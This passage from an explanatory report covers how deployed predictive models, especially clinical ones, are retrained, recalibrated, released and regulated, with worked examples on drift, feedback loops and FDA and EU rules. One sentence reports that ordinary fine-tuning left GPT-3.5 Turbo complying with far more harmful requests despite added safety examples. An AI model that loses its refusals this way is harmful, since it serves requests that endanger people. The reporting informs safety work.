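ADWIN retrains equally often at both retraining costs because it doesn't take cost into account. The forecasting method does adjust to cost, but when retraining cost was low, it closed only about a third of the gap between ADWIN and perfect knowledge. According to the paper's abstract, the forecasting method consistently beat existing methods on seven datasets, but in the main results it had the lowest cost on six, and CARA did slightly better on flight delays.

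Sadeghian and colleagues tested a more cautious policy that retrains the model only if a detector has signalled drift, at least 70% of the required labels have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise, it alerts a person. Every new model must pass a trial in live use, and the software rolls back any that do badly.

They had predicted that the cautious policy would never do meaningfully worse than simpler ones, but it did. When retraining was cheap, policies that retrained often did best. When it was more expensive, the cautious policy beat retraining on a schedule, retraining when drift was detected and doing nothing, but only on four of the 13 data streams and within a limited range of costs. In a test with temporarily corrupted inputs, it rolled back as intended but still did worse than policies that simply retrained. Perhaps those policies soon replaced any model they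 had trained on bad data, which would not happen at a hospital that retrains once a year.

### How much old data to keep

Old data may describe a world that no longer exists, but discarding them leaves fewer examples. Suppose a bank makes 100 loans a day and estimates the default rate from the last W days. The rate is about 10% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a day. The average loan in the window is W/2 days old, so the estimate lags behind the true rate by 0.005 × W points. The sampling error shrinks as the window grows:

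| Window | Error from old data | Sampling error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.04 points | 1.13 points | 1.13 points |
| 56 days | 0.28 points | 0.40 points | 0.49 points |
| 365 days | 1.83 points | 0.16 points | 1.83 points |

The best window here is about 56 days. If the rate rose ten times as fast, it would be about 12 days. A real model estimates many numbers and usually needs more data than this. It may also need at least a full year of data to learn seasonal patterns.

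Retraining a model on only a short window of recent data can make it less accurate. In Dasari's loan data, models that updated after every case reached 71.5% accuracy without scheduled retraining and 70.2% with it. Dasari attributes the difference to the full retrainings, each of which used a small set of recent cases and briefly erased what the model had learned before.

Fine-tuning a model can also erase old abilities, because the loss covers only the new examples. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If engineers fine-tune a gun detector only on footage from new cameras, it may get worse on footage from the old cameras, which is a problem if half the schools still use them.

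The usual protection is to mix old examples into the new training data. This protects only the abilities those examples cover, and sometimes only partly. When Qi and colleagues added safety examples to an ordinary fine-tuning set, as described earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo still complied with far more harmful requests than it had before fine-tuning.

### Updates that break cases that used to work

Like the language model updates described earlier, a new version of a predictive model can be better on average and still break some cases. Suppose an old and a new version answer the same 1,000 test cases. The new one corrects 60 of the old one's mistakes and makes 40 new ones, so accuracy rises by two percentage points. A standard test compares only these 100 cases:

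z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2

A difference this large would be fairly unlikely if the two versions were equally good. Sadeghian and colleagues require a z-score of only 1 before they keep a new model. A model that was no better than the old one would reach that threshold about 16% of the time.

But the test doesn't account for which cases broke. If 15 of the 40 come from a group of 50 patients, and none of the 60 corrections do, accuracy in that group falls by 30 percentage points. New mistakes can also do more harm than old ones. A nurse may have learned to double-check the old model's advice on kidney patients and trust it on heart patients. If the new version is better on kidney patients but worse on heart patients, her habits will lead her to accept its new mistakes without checking.

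Some of these changes come from chance in training. Engineers can estimate how many by retraining the old version with different random numbers. If that alone breaks 30 cases, the new data probably didn't cause most of the 40, and averaging several models' predictions may prevent many of them.

Teams can also keep a list of cases that every new version must get right and, before release, have someone read the cases that the previous version got right but the new one gets wrong. The list doesn't protect cases that aren't on it, and earlier research on language models found no warning sign that reliably identified newly wrong answers in advance.

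### Recalibrating or refitting a clinical model

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities and leaves the rest of the model alone:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Engineers estimate a and b from data on recent patients. In the EuroSCORE example, the average predicted risk of death after heart surgery was 7.6% and the actual rate was 2.8%. Keeping b at 1 and lowering everyone's odds by about 65% would bring the average prediction close to the actual rate. A predicted risk of 20% would then become about 8%.

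Refitting estimates all the model's weights again, so it can account for changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome, which recalibration can't. Suppose diabetic and other patients both had a 20% risk, the two groups are equally large, and a new drug halves the risk for diabetics. Recalibration would give everyone 15%, while refitting could recover the true risks of 10% for diabetics and 20% for the others.

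But refitting needs much more data. An old, rough rule is to have ten events, here deaths, for each number a model estimates. At a death rate of 2.8%, recalibration with two numbers would need about 700 operations, while refitting a model with 20 inputs would need about 7,500. If a hospital has fewer operations, refitting could easily replace good weights with ones that reflect chance. So it makes sense to try recalibration first and adopt a refitted model only if it predicts clearly better on patients neither version has seen.

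The emergency department simulation shows why hospitals should check more than one measure. The original model's AUC was slightly higher in later years than in its training data, but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Recalibration might have corrected much of that error, but it couldn't have raised the AUC from 0.875 to 0.893, because with a positive b it keeps patients in the same order.

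Both methods depend on recent outcomes being a fair test of the model's predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors then prevent with fluids and drugs. Recalibrating on those patients would lower the scores that had prompted the treatment.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

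Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated what happens when hospitals retrain on such records. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes the study, which used 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems, in New York and Boston. It covered three situations:

- A hospital used a model that predicted deaths, then retrained it. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* adds that the researchers held sensitivity at 90%, so the loss means more false alarms for the same share of deaths caught.
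- A hospital used a model for acute kidney injury and later built one for deaths. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because preventing kidney injury had also prevented some deaths.
- A hospital used both models at once. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on assumptions about how often doctors act on a prediction and how well the treatment works. If doctors ignored the model, its predictions couldn't change the outcomes. Retraining helped in the emergency department study, but that study replayed stored records that its model couldn't have influenced. The two results are therefore compatible, but only Vaid's simulation includes the effect of predictions on outcomes, which a hospital would face once it started using a model.

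Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give an example of how this affects a patient. The patient's risk is 50% with ordinary care and 10% with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. In numbers:

actual risk = 50% − 0.8 × score

The first model correctly predicts a 50% risk, so the patient gets full treatment and the risk falls to 10%. A model retrained on such patients predicts 10%, so the next similar patient gets little treatment and has a 42% risk. With further retraining, the prediction swings up and down until it settles near 28%. It then matches the outcomes, but patients get only a little more than half the treatment they should.

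Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients according to best practice, and the hospital trains the next model on their outcomes. Patients who got a score but no treatment can't replace the holdout set, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

Holding patients out seems unethical, since they lose the benefit of the model. The paper argues that the alternative is often worse, because a badly updated model harms everyone else. The size of the group matters. Suppose h is the harm to each held-out patient, and an imprecise model trained on n patients does a harm of a/n to each of the others. For N patients in total, the harm is:

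h × n + (a/n) × (N − n)

This is lowest when n = √(a × N/h). If a is 100 times h and there are 100,000 patients, the hospital should hold out about 3,200 of them, or 3%. The paper proves that, under its assumptions about drift and learning, total harm over repeated updates can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), so with eight times as many patients it would be only about four times as large.

The argument is strongest for a score with a moderate benefit in a large population. The paper's example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The score helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Withholding a score that prevented many deaths would be much harder to justify, and the scheme would be much harder to run in a small hospital.

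Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record which patients a prediction affected, and how. Most methods for correcting the effect need this information, and ordinary records often lack it. Vaid and colleagues also advise developers to simulate their updating plan at each hospital before using it there. Neither step removes the problem, but without them a hospital may not notice it.

The problem also arises outside simulations. Scotland's SPARRA score predicts emergency hospital admissions, and GPs could already see scores from version 3 when the health service was preparing version 4. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* lists the possible effect of GPs acting on those scores as a practical difficulty in releasing the new version.

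### Releasing a new version safely

A careful release has five parts:

1. Engineers test the old and new versions on a frozen test set, which nobody uses for training or changes between versions. They add a second set of recent cases, because the frozen one becomes outdated.
2. In shadow running, the new version processes live requests but nobody sees its outputs. This finds crashes, slow responses and training–serving skew. It can't show how people would react to the outputs.
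3. If shadow running goes well, a canary release follows.
4. A stopping rule, written beforehand, states which results end the trial. Without one, a team that has worked on an update for months may keep finding reasons to continue.
5. Engineers practise the rollback before they need it. The old model may no longer work if somebody has since changed the input format or deleted its configuration.

SPARRA's developers couldn't take the trained model out of the secure environment that held the patient data, so they rebuilt the data preparation outside it until every input matched, then retrained the model. They also had to compare the new model's AUC and calibration with the original's.

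Sadeghian and colleagues' trial gives an example of a stopping rule. The new model first handles 20% of cases, then all of them while the old model keeps running in the background. The software rolls back if the new model's accuracy falls below the old one's by more than a set margin, if it does worse than always giving the most common answer, or if the inputs look corrupted. It also rolls back if labels stop arriving, because it can then no longer measure the new model's accuracy. After corruption, it blocks retraining until the inputs have been clean for 200 cases in a row or a time limit has passed.

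They considered stopping whenever the two models disagreed too often, but rejected this because a good new model should disagree with the outdated one almost every time if the correct answers have reversed. Instead, they check, without using labels, whether the new model gives the same answer to everything while the old model's answers still vary.

Safety checks take time. With the paper's default settings and a label delay of 800 cases, a full cycle from drift to release takes about 6,390 cases. A clinic that sees 50 patients a day would need more than four months to complete the cycle, and conditions might change again before then.

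When a retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 data streams. This is a good argument against long trials for a music recommender, whose mistakes do little harm. In a hospital, one bad release can do far more harm than one wrong prediction, so the result is little help in deciding whether hospitals should skip the trial.

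Even a well-practised rollback changes only what the model does next. It doesn't undo the effects of advice that users have already followed or delete bad outputs from records that may be used to train the next version.

### US rules on medical devices

Regulators want to check medical software before patients depend on it, but a full review of every retraining would discourage useful updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan when they first seek permission to sell a device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in 2022. The FDA's final guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

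A predetermined change control plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application each time. Changes outside the plan may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA says its guidance documents don't create legally enforceable duties (quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens).

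A plan's value depends on the tests it contains. Commenting on an earlier FDA proposal, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warned that letting developers update models without fresh approval could allow bias from altered outcomes to go unnoticed. The same could happen under a plan that promised yearly retraining and tested each version only on patients whose care the previous version had influenced.

### EU rules and their new dates

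Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. It is less clear whether the article covers a model that stays fixed between yearly retrainings, although Vaid's simulation suggests that such a model can have the same problem.

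Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, following a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. The Act also has a rough equivalent of the FDA's change plans. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but for systems that continue to learn, changes the provider described in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

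None of these duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
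|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems under the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission also has to publish guidance on post-market monitoring, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). EU device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their medical devices, so hospital software is still regulated despite the delay. The delay matters more for hiring and lending models, because until December 2027 the Act doesn't require their providers to check whether the models are getting worse.
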